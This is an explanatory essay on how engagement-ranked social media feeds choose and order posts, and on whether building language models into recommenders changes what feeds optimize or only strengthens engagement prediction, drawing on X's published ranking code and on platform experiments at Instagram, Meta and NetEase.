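# Language models in recommender systems: a new objective or stronger engagement optimization?

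## How an engagement-ranked feed works and where language models enter it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on an online service, such as the posts in an Instagram feed, the next video on YouTube, or the accounts that X suggests following. Most large social platforms rank items mainly by predicted engagement, a forecast of measurable behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. They now also build large language models into the ranking. A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. The same kind of network can forecast which post a user will like, rate a post's tone, or rewrite the recommender's code.

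Researchers and companies disagree about how language models change a feed. Some think the models only make the system better at maximizing engagement, which it already did. Others think that software able to read posts can finally rank them by what people say they want instead of what they tap. Another worry is that the goal changes without anyone choosing a new one, because language models take over steps that engineers used to specify. These views are hard to judge without knowing how a feed is made, because people use "goal" to refer to several different parts of a production system.

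### From millions of posts to one screen

A social media company wants advertising revenue and users who come back, but a program can't pick the next post by these goals directly because nobody can measure how that single choice affects them. Companies usually rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they can't measure in time, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. They use the user's behaviour as the proxy because every post a user sees produces some immediate feedback, even if the user only scrolls past. Which behaviour they choose matters a lot. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, but this led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time.

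Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced the common design together from company posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. The pipeline starts with moderation, where automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules. Retrieval comes next (they call it candidate generation). It cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to 500 or so that might plausibly interest this user, and it has to be cheap to run. A feed that shows only accounts the user follows can simply collect their new posts. A feed that recommends strangers' posts usually turns the user and every item into embeddings, lists of numbers that a model arranges so that similar things lie close together. Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, write the candidates for a user $u$ as

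$$C(u)=\{\,i \in I : \mathrm{sim}(f_u,f_i)\ge \tau\,\}$$

where $I$ is the whole inventory, $f_u$ and $f_i$ are the embeddings of the user and the item, $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity measure such as the dot product, and $\tau$ is a cut-off. An item below the cut-off is gone, however well a later stage would have scored it.

Ranking then scores the remaining items. One or more models, trained on logs of what users did, predict the probability that this user will like the item, reply to it, share it and so on. At this step, the models are meant only to predict accurately. If they give posts a 0.06 probability of a reply, users should reply about six of every hundred times those posts are shown. The training doesn't determine whether a reply is a good thing.

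That judgment comes in with the scoring weights, the numbers that combine the forecasts into one score per item:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the forecast for action $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sum as the basis of ranking on Instagram Feed, where the late ranking stage scores a few hundred candidates per request. The paper also shows that a forecast can depend heavily on the viewer rather than the post, since Instagram's like forecast has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking things.

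*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms or adjustments beyond those in the sum. Some have little to do with engagement, such as a spam score or a prediction of how the user would answer the survey question "is this post worth your time?" Weights can also be negative. In the code that X (2026) published for its For You feed, a predicted block, mute or report lowers the score.

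A model that makes several forecasts at once has a second set of weights, inside its training, and people easily confuse the two sets. Raja and colleagues write the training loss (the total error that training tries to shrink) as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{click}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{dwell}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{engage}}$$

where dwell is the time a user spends on an item. The $\lambda$s set how hard the training works to get each forecast right. The $w$s set how much a forecast counts once the model has made it. An engineer who raises the $\lambda$ on clicks should get more accurate click forecasts, but that alone gives clickable posts no bonus.

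Companies choose the scoring weights in different ways. Staff may set them by hand, personalize them, or change them when the interface changes. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a bigger like button, which people are more likely to tap, so a like becomes weaker evidence of value. Instagram runs an automated search on live traffic for the weights that do best on a few company-level measures.

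After scoring the items, the system reranks them, taking the whole list into account. Instagram's Explore page penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping how many similar videos appear close together. The system may then apply more filters before it shows the user the top of the list.

### The tests that decide what stays

Engineers change the system all the time, and they mostly use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of the system and compares the results. Cunningham and colleagues say a typical test lasts one to two weeks.

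Changes to the formula can have tiny effects. Chen and colleagues describe six changes to Instagram's formula, one of which was launched because it raised sessions, or separate visits to the app, by 0.066%. They consider even a small relative gain in sessions practically meaningful at Instagram's scale. They retested the change about eight weeks later, after the company had kept retuning the other weights. The change was still in place and still raised time spent in the feed by about 0.2%, but its effect on sessions was no longer distinguishable from noise.

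The measure used to decide what ships also varies between launches, and it isn't always more engagement. Another of the six terms predicts whether a viewer will tap "See more" to ask for posts like a recommended one. It shipped because it produced a 0.63% increase in a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, even though it cut time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

Short experiments can be misleading about the long-term effects of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment in which a random group of users got a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The biggest change was the removal of the terms against clickbait and ad farms. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items displayed), but after two years they were less active. A company that looked only at the first month would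 have had a reason to drop the quality terms, even if activity was its only goal.

### Five meanings of "objective"

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the claim "platforms maximize X" has four possible meanings. X may be a company-wide goal, a measure that judges a team over six to twelve months, a measure that decides a launch, or a term in the ranking formula. Their hierarchy stops at the formula. Language models often enter further down, in training, so it helps to add two levels there and to treat both experimental measures as one. That gives five, from the inside out:

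1. The training label is the recorded behaviour that counts as success when a predictor learns. Instagram's engineers added a label under which a video view succeeds only if it lasts longer than about three quarters of the views of videos of similar length. The resulting forecast has almost no correlation with duration (−0.017, against 0.216 for the ordinary forecast of time spent), so a video gains little from merely being long.
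2. The reward is the quantity a model trains to increase, often added up over a session. YouTube's watch page uses a ranker of this kind, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe. Its reward combines various engagement and user signals. A feed that only forecasts actions and adds them up has labels but no separate reward.
3. The scoring weights set the exchange rate between actions. They can change fast: on Instagram, a new term in the formula is a configuration change that ships within hours. Twitter stored its weights apart from its code because it adjusted them so often, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*
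4. The launch metric is the measure that decides whether a tested change survives. Companies often call it a north star metric. It can be almost anything that a company logs. Twitter's 2023 code fed measures of Elon Musk's own experience of the site into the company's experiment platform, as Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, pointed out.
5. The business goal is what the company wants from all this, usually revenue and a large daily audience. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, trace the incentive for companies that live on advertising: more time on the service means more advertisements seen, and also more data for aiming the next ones.

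Systems can set the relative value of user actions at different stages. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which fixed rules first assign a value to each kind of past action, and a neural network then learns to predict that value directly. Such a ranker needs no separate weights for likes and replies when it orders the feed, because the rules used to label the training data already set how much each action counts. Someone who looked only for scoring weights would miss the values set in those rules.

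Wang and colleagues give the relation between the inner and outer levels in two lines:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi), \qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi))$$

The first line is ordinary training, which finds the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest error, given logs $\mathcal{D}$ and a configuration $\Phi$. In the second line, the engineering team looks for the configuration whose trained model does best on the launch metrics $\mathcal{M}$, within limits such as training cost. $\Phi$ includes the definition of the reward, along with the learning rate and the network's architecture. A new reward therefore gives the model a new training goal, but for the team it is one more setting to adjust to improve the same launch metrics $\mathcal{M}$.

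Much of the argument about feeds comes from people discussing different levels of the system. Suppose a company adds predicted survey answers to its ranking formula, and keeps them because the test group opened the app more often. (This is realistic, since five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used item surveys, and several said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention.) The company can truthfully say that its feed now ranks by what people call worth their time, and a critic can truthfully reply that the feed still optimizes for return visits, because the company means the scoring weights and the critic means the launch metric. More evidence won't settle the disagreement until they notice this difference. The levels can also get mixed within a single document. Wang and colleagues define the ultimate goal of YouTube's ranking as long-term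 user satisfaction, but in their abstract they describe the reward functions as targeting "long-term user engagement".

### Two posts and two ways to reorder them

The order of a feed is poor evidence about its objective, as a hypothetical example shows. A model predicts that a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.02. It predicts a like for post B with probability 0.05 and a reply with probability 0.06. The scoring weights are 1 for a like and 10 for a reply.

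| | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, weights 1 and 10 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | B |
| Better model corrects B's reply forecast to 0.02, same weights | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | A |
| Original forecasts, weights 1 and 1 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 | A |

The order of the posts changes in both the second and third rows, but the objective changes only in the third. In the second row, a reply is still worth ten likes. The old model had overrated B, so the feed showed a post worth 0.25 first when it had one worth 0.30. The better model puts the 0.30 post first, which is all that "stronger optimization" means. In the third row, the forecasts are unchanged, but someone has decided that a reply is worth no more than a like.

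The user sees A on top in either case and can't tell which of the two happened, but they differ in how the ranking responds to later changes in the weights. With the original forecasts, B leads whenever a reply counts for more than 1.25 likes. With the corrected forecast, both posts have the same chance of a reply and A has the better chance of a like, so B can't regain the lead under any positive weights. A weight of ten is modest compared with the weights that Twitter published, 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, which make a reply worth 27 likes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study that simulates X's ranking, takes its numbers from those weights.

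The example defines the objective as the scoring weights, and the count depends on that definition. If the company moved to equal weights because an automated search found that they bring in more visits, the launch metric was the same in all three rows.

### Where language models come in

Language models enter this machinery at five points, and they don't all touch the same level.

- The ranker's architecture can be a language model's: X forecasts engagement with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which it ported from xAI's Grok-1.
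- Language models can supply content features, turning the text or images of a new post into an embedding or a category that the ranker can use before anyone has reacted to the post.
- User-facing controls can accept plain language, as Facebook's have since October 2026, when Meta began to take requests in users' own words and combine them with its existing signals, according to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*
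- A language-model scorer reads each post and rates it on a described quality, as in the system of Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which labels the values a post expresses and ranks by a weighted combination of the labels.
- Optimization agents, language models with tools, can propose and test changes to the recommender, from YouTube's agents, which edit even the reward, to the one in *MLE Agents* (2026), whose changes to a production search ranker raised search volume by 0.23%.

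A platform that "uses a language model to rank" may or may not have changed its objective. A company can adopt a new architecture and keep every label and weight the same. If it uses the model as a scorer instead, someone must decide which quality to describe to the model and how much the score should count.

### Separating the model from the goal

The comparison that the question needs has two parts, whether the model changed and whether the objective changed:

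| | Objective unchanged | Objective changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | The existing feed, which serves as the control group in a test | New weights on the old forecasts |
| Model changed | A better predictor with the old labels, weights and launch metric | A language-model scorer whose ratings enter the formula as a new term |

Some studies isolate a single cell. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* belongs in the top right because its simulation varies only the scoring rule. For the bottom left, Wang and colleagues supply a practical test. If the old training loss can still rank the old model against the new one, the objective has not changed at the level of training. When an agent changes the network's architecture at YouTube, the loss is still defined the same way, so a lower loss means a closer fit to the same labels. Changing the reward makes the losses incomparable,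 since a model that learns only from clicks will have a lower loss than one that learns from both clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to learn.

Most of the hope about language models lies in the bottom right, but cases there often fit less cleanly than they appear to. *Alexandria* (2025) is a browser extension that reorders a user's feed on X. A language model rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on each value in a library, the user sets sliders for how much each value should count, and the extension ranks posts by the sum of ratings times slider weights. This is the engagement formula with ratings in place of probabilities and weights set by the user instead of the company. But the extension reorders only about 70 posts collected from the For You timeline, which X's engagement ranking has already selected, so the new objective applies only to the final ordering.

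Facebook's typed requests are harder to classify. If the ranker uses a request only to help predict what the user will tap, the model has a new input but the same objective. If the request can override that prediction, the scoring has changed. Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next, and the answer would determine which category these requests belong in.

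The table also has to be filled in separately for each level. Instagram's automated search continually changes the scoring weights but keeps the measures it searches against fixed, so the system belongs in the right-hand column at the level of the weights and in the left-hand column at the level of the measures. When a company ships a new ranker and new weights together, a before-and-after comparison gives only their joint effect. To separate the two effects, the company would have to run all four cells at once on randomly assigned users. Chen and colleagues did something close to this for Instagram's scoring terms. For each term, they ran separate arms with the old form, the new form, both and neither, each on 3% of traffic.

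## The view that language models only strengthen engagement optimization

One view of language models in feeds is that they make a platform better at predicting behaviour and leave everything else alone. The case for it has four steps:

1. The language model replaces an older component that predicted what users would do.
2. Engineers train it on the same records of clicks, likes, replies and watch time.
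3. Its forecasts enter the same kind of score, a weighted sum of predicted actions.
4. The company keeps the new version if engagement rises in an A/B test.

On this view, the objective hasn't changed, because training on the same records keeps the same labels, using the same score keeps the relative weights of different actions, and running the same test keeps the launch metric. Nobody thinks a new neural network changes what the company wants from its business. The argument depends on its opening step, that the language model replaces an existing component. A component that replaces nothing, such as one that checks posts for cruelty, could introduce a purpose the old system lacked.

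If all of this holds, only accuracy can change. Suppose that showing post $x$ is truly worth $s(x)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)$, where the $p_j$ are now the real probabilities of each action, and that the forecast for action $j$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon_j$. The system picks the post $\hat{x}$ with the highest forecast score, while the best post is $x^*$. Then

$$s(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; s(x^*) - 2\sum_j |w_j|\,\varepsilon_j$$

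because the system can overrate the post it picks by at most $\sum_j |w_j|\,\varepsilon_j$, and underrate the best post by at most the same amount. A better model shrinks the errors, so the feed gets closer to the highest score the weights allow. The weights stay where the company put them.

The reasoning is valid, but each step is a factual claim that can be true of one component in a pipeline but not another. X is a good place to check these claims because it has published much of its ranking code.

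### How X's For You feed picks posts

The code that X released in January 2026 replaced a system whose code it first published in March 2023. In the 2023 system, a simple statistical model called the Light Ranker narrowed the pool of posts. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then took in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. Engineers had to design many such features by hand. One of them, a reputation score from 0 to 100, was still in the 2025 version of the code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite it in *A Code-Level Audit of X* as an example of a component that outsiders can fully inspect.

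X announced that its 2026 system relies on a transformer that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares, and that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system."

Posts reach that transformer by two routes. A service called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the ones from accounts the user follows. X finds posts from other accounts with the retrieval half of a system called Phoenix, which picks the posts whose embeddings best match an embedding built from the user's features and engagement history. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

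The other half of Phoenix, the ranker, takes in the user's engagement history and the candidate posts, and estimates the probability of each kind of action on each post. In a chatbot, a transformer computes each new word from all the words before it, but X's engineers blocked the equivalent connections between candidates. A post's probabilities therefore depend on the user's history and the post itself, not on the other posts in the batch. This also lets X reuse scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, found that the feed stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so a quick refresh can reuse them without running the model again.

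Phoenix therefore replaces the Heavy Ranker, and X describes it as learning relevance "from user engagement sequences". The first two steps of the argument look right for this component. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 2023 release, Narayanan called Twitter's system "a standard engagement prediction algorithm", and that description still fits Phoenix.

### What "Grok-based" means

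Phoenix, the ranker that X calls a "Grok-based transformer", shares a design with a language model because X adapted Grok-1's transformer code for recommendation. But its inputs differ from a language model's, and it doesn't use xAI's chatbot to read posts and decide which ones are good.

Unlike a language model, which starts from words, Phoenix starts from identifiers, the numbers used in X's databases to distinguish users, authors and posts. Several hash functions, fixed formulas that convert a number into a position in a table, each select a row of learned values, and the model builds its embedding from those rows. This procedure does not use the post's text. If two people post the same sentence, the model starts from two different embeddings. If one person posts a careful correction and then a hoax, the ranker can distinguish the two posts only by their identifiers and by what it has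 learned about how people interact with them.

The small demonstration model that X released in May 2026 presumably stores nearly everything it has learned in embeddings of particular users, authors and posts. It has two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has roughly $12d^2$ parameters, so the two layers together have about 1.6 million, or some six megabytes. The archive is about three gigabytes, and most of the rest is presumably embedding tables. The production model is larger and X hasn't released it, so its proportions may differ.

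This makes Phoenix a very clear example of stronger engagement prediction, but weaker evidence about language models. Phoenix has a language model's architecture but cannot read posts, and people who hope for better feeds are counting on that ability. Showing that software able to understand posts would still be used to optimize engagement would require a different example.

X does run software that reads posts. In May it added Grox, a separate service with classifiers and embedders for detecting spam, categorizing posts and enforcing the platform's rules. Grox operates mostly outside the ranker. None of these jobs is to predict whether a user will like a post, so the claim that the language model replaces an engagement predictor is false for Grox. X doesn't show a post it has removed as spam, however likely the user was to reply to it. X did similar things before Phoenix. In the 2025 code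 that Bekavac and Mayer audited, one component attached annotations from the Grok language model to each post, and another filtered out posts that Grok had flagged as spam.

It is hard to say how much Grox affects what people see, because the code doesn't fully show how its labels pass through the live system and X has kept Grox's prompts private. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted 26 visibility checks that apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so the same post can reach an author's followers and be kept out of everyone else's feed. A critic who looked only at the ranking formula would miss these checks, which determine who is eligible for a large audience.

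### The predicted actions and their weights

The number of actions X predicts varies by release and by file. The description accompanying the January and May releases lists 15. X wants more of eleven of these, including likes, replies, reposts, profile clicks, time spent on a post and new follows. The other four are tapping "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The code itself had 19 outputs in May and about sixty by August, including whether a user will send a post by direct message and how many seconds they will look at it.

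In the first half of 2026, outsiders could see the formula but not the values of its weights. The January and May descriptions give only the signs of the weights. Researchers called the January code "redacted", as Çelebi (2026) reported in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*. On August 13, 2026, X published the weights in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, describes this as the last major release and lists Phoenix's trained parameters among the things X still withholds.

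With the August weights, the score can be compared with the one Twitter published in 2023. The older numbers below come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Messing, and the newer ones come from the table the agency Foreground Digital (2026) compiled in *X published the real rules of reach*.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
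| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75.0 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20.0 |

The score has the same form as before, but its weights have changed. A reply now counts as much as ten likes instead of 27, and the largest positive weight is on an action that wasn't in the older list. Profile clicks, which the 2023 ranker also predicted, now have a weight of zero.

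The new model's forecasts enter the same kind of score as before, but X's feed no longer prioritizes the same things. The new model is probably not responsible for that change, since anyone with access to the old configuration could have made the same edits to the Heavy Ranker's weights. But a comparison of the 2023 and 2026 feeds would still mix the effects of the new model with those of the changed priorities.

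Commentators have argued a good deal about how to read these numbers. The weight on a report is −234, and dividing by the 0.5 for a like gives 468, so a claim went around that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls this a myth, because the formula uses predictions about one viewer and has no term for the likes or reports a post has already received. That is correct about how X scores a post. But the ratio does describe what the ranking maximizes. Let $A_j$ be 1 if the viewer takes action $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the forecasts are accurate, then

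$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j A_j\Big] = \sum_j w_j\,p_j$$

and a system that ranks by the right-hand side will, before any later adjustments, give up 468 expected likes to avoid one expected report. A comment in X's code explains that the weights reflect how rare an action is as well as how much X values it. This tells us something about why engineers chose the numbers, but the trade-off in the ranking is the same whatever their reasons were.

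The large negative weights also mean that stronger engagement optimization could show people fewer posts that they would mute or report. An error of 0.001 in the forecast of a report moves a post's score by 0.234, as much as an error of 0.468 in the forecast of a like. Better forecasts of rare actions with large weights can therefore make scores much more accurate, and four of those actions are ways for users to reject content. A more accurate Phoenix could then show fewer unwanted posts even with the weights fixed. X hasn't published the accuracy of these forecasts, so nobody outside the company knows whether this has happened.

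Changing a weight by hand can matter more than a better forecast. X now adds 15 to the weight on replies for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. If such a post has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply, the added weight triples its score from those two actions, from 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 to 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, with no change in the model's forecasts.

The published code doesn't show whether X keeps what raises engagement, which is the last step of the argument. The code can withhold a fixed share of post and viewer pairs from the feed for experiments, though this is off by default. The weights and filters don't show how X judges whether an experiment succeeded.

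### Two tests on live traffic

Company experiments help with the missing step, and they also cover models that do read text. The cleaner of two recent ones is *L2Rec* (Pan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from NetEase Cloud Music. *L2Rec* freezes the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and trains two sets of small add-on parameters. With one set, the model reads the text descriptions of everything a user has interacted with. With the other, it processes the same history as a sequence of items, each represented by a single embedding, so it can learn patterns in the order of the user's choices. A final step combines the two results into one embedding for the user.

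The main part of the training loss is

$$\text{loss}(u) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\in K}\exp(r_{u,k}-r_{u,c})\Big)$$

where $r_{u,i}$ measures how close user $u$'s embedding is to item $i$'s, $c$ is the item the user actually went on to interact with, and $K$ is a sample of other items. Training pulls the user towards what they chose and pushes them away from the rest. The label is still behaviour. What the language model adds is a better description of the user and the item.

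Their offline tests show how much the model depends on that label. On data from a social platform, the full system scored 0.1198 on a measure of how high it ranks the user's actual next item in a list of ten. The same language model without any training on behaviour scored 0.0726, well below the 0.1015 of SASRec, an older sequence model that doesn't use text. General knowledge of language wasn't much use for this task until the researchers trained the model to predict choices. Text did help after that training, since removing the text view cut the full system's score by 17.9%.

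The live test ran for a month, from April to May 2025, on the home feed of a social platform with about 1.5 million daily users. Pan and colleagues gave 6% of the traffic the new embeddings and left the rest of the matching and ranking pipeline unchanged, which makes this close to the ideal experiment for the view. Click-through rose by 9.24% and the reply rate by 3.15%, both statistically significant and large gains for a mature platform. But the paper gives no results for time spent, return visits, hidden posts or surveys, and it doesn't describe a decision to launch. It shows that a language model can raise engagement under an unchanged objective, but not that engagement determined whether the platform adopted the model.

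*NEXT* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that fits the argument much less well. It tries to work out what a viewer would logically want after a video. If a clip is marked "part two", the system looks for part three. If a clip shows the start of an experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text writes a search query for the outcome, sends it to Meta's existing video search, and checks whether any result follows on from the clip. The system stores the best matches in advance and inserts one into the feed when a user finishes, likes or saves the first video.

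The steps of the argument fare very differently here:

- NEXT replaces nothing. Meta added it as an extra source of candidates beside a recommender that already worked well.
- Engagement logs weren't the model's training label. In one stage, the model writes down what it sees in an image, and a second, frozen model tries to answer questions from those notes alone. The reward is the share of answers that are right, $R=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} r(\hat{a}_q,a^*_q)$, where $\hat{a}_q$ is the answer given to question $q$ and $a^*_q$ is the correct one.
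- If only one stored match exists, it goes straight into the feed without the usual ranking. The production ranker chooses only when there are several.

The system does use behaviour. Liu and colleagues also collect possible matches from searches people make right after a video, from comments such as "part 2?", and from the order in which users watch things. But the model checks whether one video follows from another, which is different from how likely someone is to watch it.

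The tests ran for several weeks on a short-video platform, at a scale of about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown rose by 0.51%, with no significant worsening in negative feedback, safety or speed. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise in distinct videos as a sign that people saw a broader range of videos. That interpretation seems too generous, because people who watch for half a percent longer would probably see about half a percent more videos anyway.

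NEXT therefore fits the argument's account of testing well but its account of training and scoring poorly. Meta trained a model for something other than engagement, then judged the result largely by watch time. Defenders of the view can fairly say that they expected this. Opponents can reply that the feed now contains videos chosen for a reason other than predicted engagement. Liu and colleagues plan to optimize the logical fit and user engagement jointly, which would give engagement a larger role in the system.

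Meta intends to use language models for much more than one source of candidates. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising, as Bekavac and Mayer report. This is a change in components, which Meta could make whether it kept or replaced its current labels and weights.

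### Goals hidden in old rules, and results nobody publishes

Companies often remove other parts of a recommender system when they adopt a better predictor, which the argument overlooks. Hand-written rules can serve goals that appear nowhere else in the system. For example, a rule might limit how often one author appears, to keep the feed varied. If engineers delete that rule and rely on a model trained on clicks, the feed stays varied only to the extent that variety gets clicks. On this objection, X could have changed its system's objective by removing "most heuristics", even if every label and weight had stayed the same.

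Much depends on what X removed. A hand-engineered feature is an input to a forecast, so dropping one should affect accuracy and leave the goal alone. A rule that adjusts scores is another matter, and the August code still has several of those. Successive posts by the same author keep 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34% of their scores, which follows from

$$m_k = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^k$$

for the author's $k$-th repeat. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their scores, and the same factor was already the default in the 2025 code. X can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place in the feed, and a later step trades some of the score for variety among the top 150 or so posts.

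So X kept at least some of the rules most likely to serve a separate goal. The objection still applies to any rules it dropped. X hasn't published a list of them, and the older code doesn't reliably show what was running, because many of its values came from outside the release. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live 2025 system depended on models, services, lists or settings missing from the public code. An outsider can therefore see that a rule was removed from the repository, but not how strongly it had shaped the feed.

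The other serious problem is selective reporting. The people who run the tests also write the papers, and they have little reason to write up a language model that didn't increase engagement. They also report the metrics their teams already track. The L2Rec paper, for example, reports two numbers, neither of which would show whether users became more or less satisfied. Selective reporting makes published gains look larger and more typical than they are. It also hides launches that companies made for other reasons, such as an Instagram change that shipped even though it reduced time spent in the feed.

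Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that the habit of measuring engagement is evidence for it, because a company can't select for a quality it doesn't measure, even if its models can detect it. But this argument holds only if the published metrics are the ones that decide launches, and papers rarely say that they are. Liu and colleagues also monitored negative feedback and safety. A bad enough result on either might have stopped the launch of NEXT despite the extra watch time, but they don't say how bad it would have had to be.

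## The view that language models let a feed pursue what people say they want

Two people watch a video of a shouting match to the end, but one enjoys it and the other feels worse and wishes they had gone to bed. The platform's log has the same entry for both, so a ranker trained on the log will recommend more shouting matches to both. People who hope that language models will improve feeds see this as a limit of the data. The unhappy viewer could write "I always watch these and I'd rather not", and software can now read both that sentence and the posts, and act on them for millions of people. On this view, companies ranked by engagement because they had no better evidence of what people wanted, and language models now give them better evidence.

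The argument is that people's words contain useful information that a click log lacks, and that a system with this information would pursue a different objective. The first claim seems true, and researchers have measured this information in several ways. The second is much less clear, since a company can also use what viewers say to better predict what they will tap next.

### Revealed and considered preferences

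Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) make the philosophical case in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...*. They distinguish revealed preferences, which are the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, which are the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control.

Outrage is one of their examples. Many users complain about how heated online discussion has become but still engage with posts that provoke them. They may underestimate how much the habit harms them over time, have no good alternative, or give in to an impulse. A click could result from any of these causes or from sincere enjoyment.

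Other values don't show up in clicks, however carefully a company interprets those clicks. Someone may want public debate to support democracy, but nothing they can tap in a feed expresses that wish. Skipping one insulting post does almost nothing for the debate, so each person has little reason to do it. This can produce a feed that most of its users would have rejected in advance.

Lazar and colleagues also argue that the data a recommender needs affects who can run one. A conventional system learns what a post is about from the people who interact with it, and what a user likes from the behaviour of similar users. It therefore needs detailed logs of many people's behaviour, which gives the largest platforms an advantage. A language model can instead read the post and the user's own description of their interests. If that works well enough, a small company, a research lab or even an individual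 could run a good recommender, perhaps without an advertising business to protect.

They describe two designs. In an "LM-assisted" recommender, a language model scores how well posts match a user, in an otherwise ordinary pipeline. In an "LM-agent" recommender, the model runs the whole process, including choosing where to search, which tools to use and when to update its record of the user's preferences. The user can read and correct that record. The agent also tracks what the feed has already shown, so it can detect when topics become repetitive. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and suggests that they could learn people's values "by directly talking about them with you".

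Lazar and colleagues think recommenders developed only inside today's dominant firms would probably inherit those firms' incentives. They could accept nearly all of the stronger-engagement view as a description of X or Meta, because their main hope is that someone other than those firms will run the ranking.

Popular versions of this view go further, such as Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin*, which claims that in AI "stated preference suddenly outranks reflex". This is roughly true of a chatbot, which relies mostly on the user's words. A feed also has years of the user's taps, and someone has to decide whether the words or the taps should count for more when they conflict.

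### How well written profiles predict what people like

Lazar and colleagues claim that users or regulators could forbid the collection of behavioural data without degrading the ranking. Researchers can test this by comparing text-based recommendations with collaborative filtering, the standard method, which recommends things that people with similar histories liked.

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry records that a user rated or viewed an item, and most entries are missing. A common way to fill the gaps is to learn a short list of numbers $a_u$ for each user and $b_i$ for each item, so that the prediction

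$$\hat{r}_{ui} = a_u \cdot b_i$$

comes close to the entries that do exist. A new user has no entries, so the method has nothing from which to learn $a_u$. Engineers call this the cold-start problem.

Researchers first valued text profiles because they were transparent and helped with new users. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argued that systems could represent people's preferences in ordinary language, which would help people understand and control their recommendations. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders for Language- and Item-based Preferences* (2023) tested language models on people's descriptions of their own tastes. With little or no training for the task, the models were competitive with collaborative filtering for users who had rated very few items.

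Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, ask whether text is useful beyond this early stage. They compare three representations of users' preferences:

- a table of interactions between users and items, which is the input to collaborative filtering;
- free-form text profiles that describe what each user likes;
- a table of readable features that a language model derives from the text profiles.

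Predictors that use the text substantially outperform collaborative filtering at cold start and remain competitive as interaction histories grow. The compact table of features retains most of the text's predictive signal. Simple ensembles of the three kinds of prediction consistently do best.

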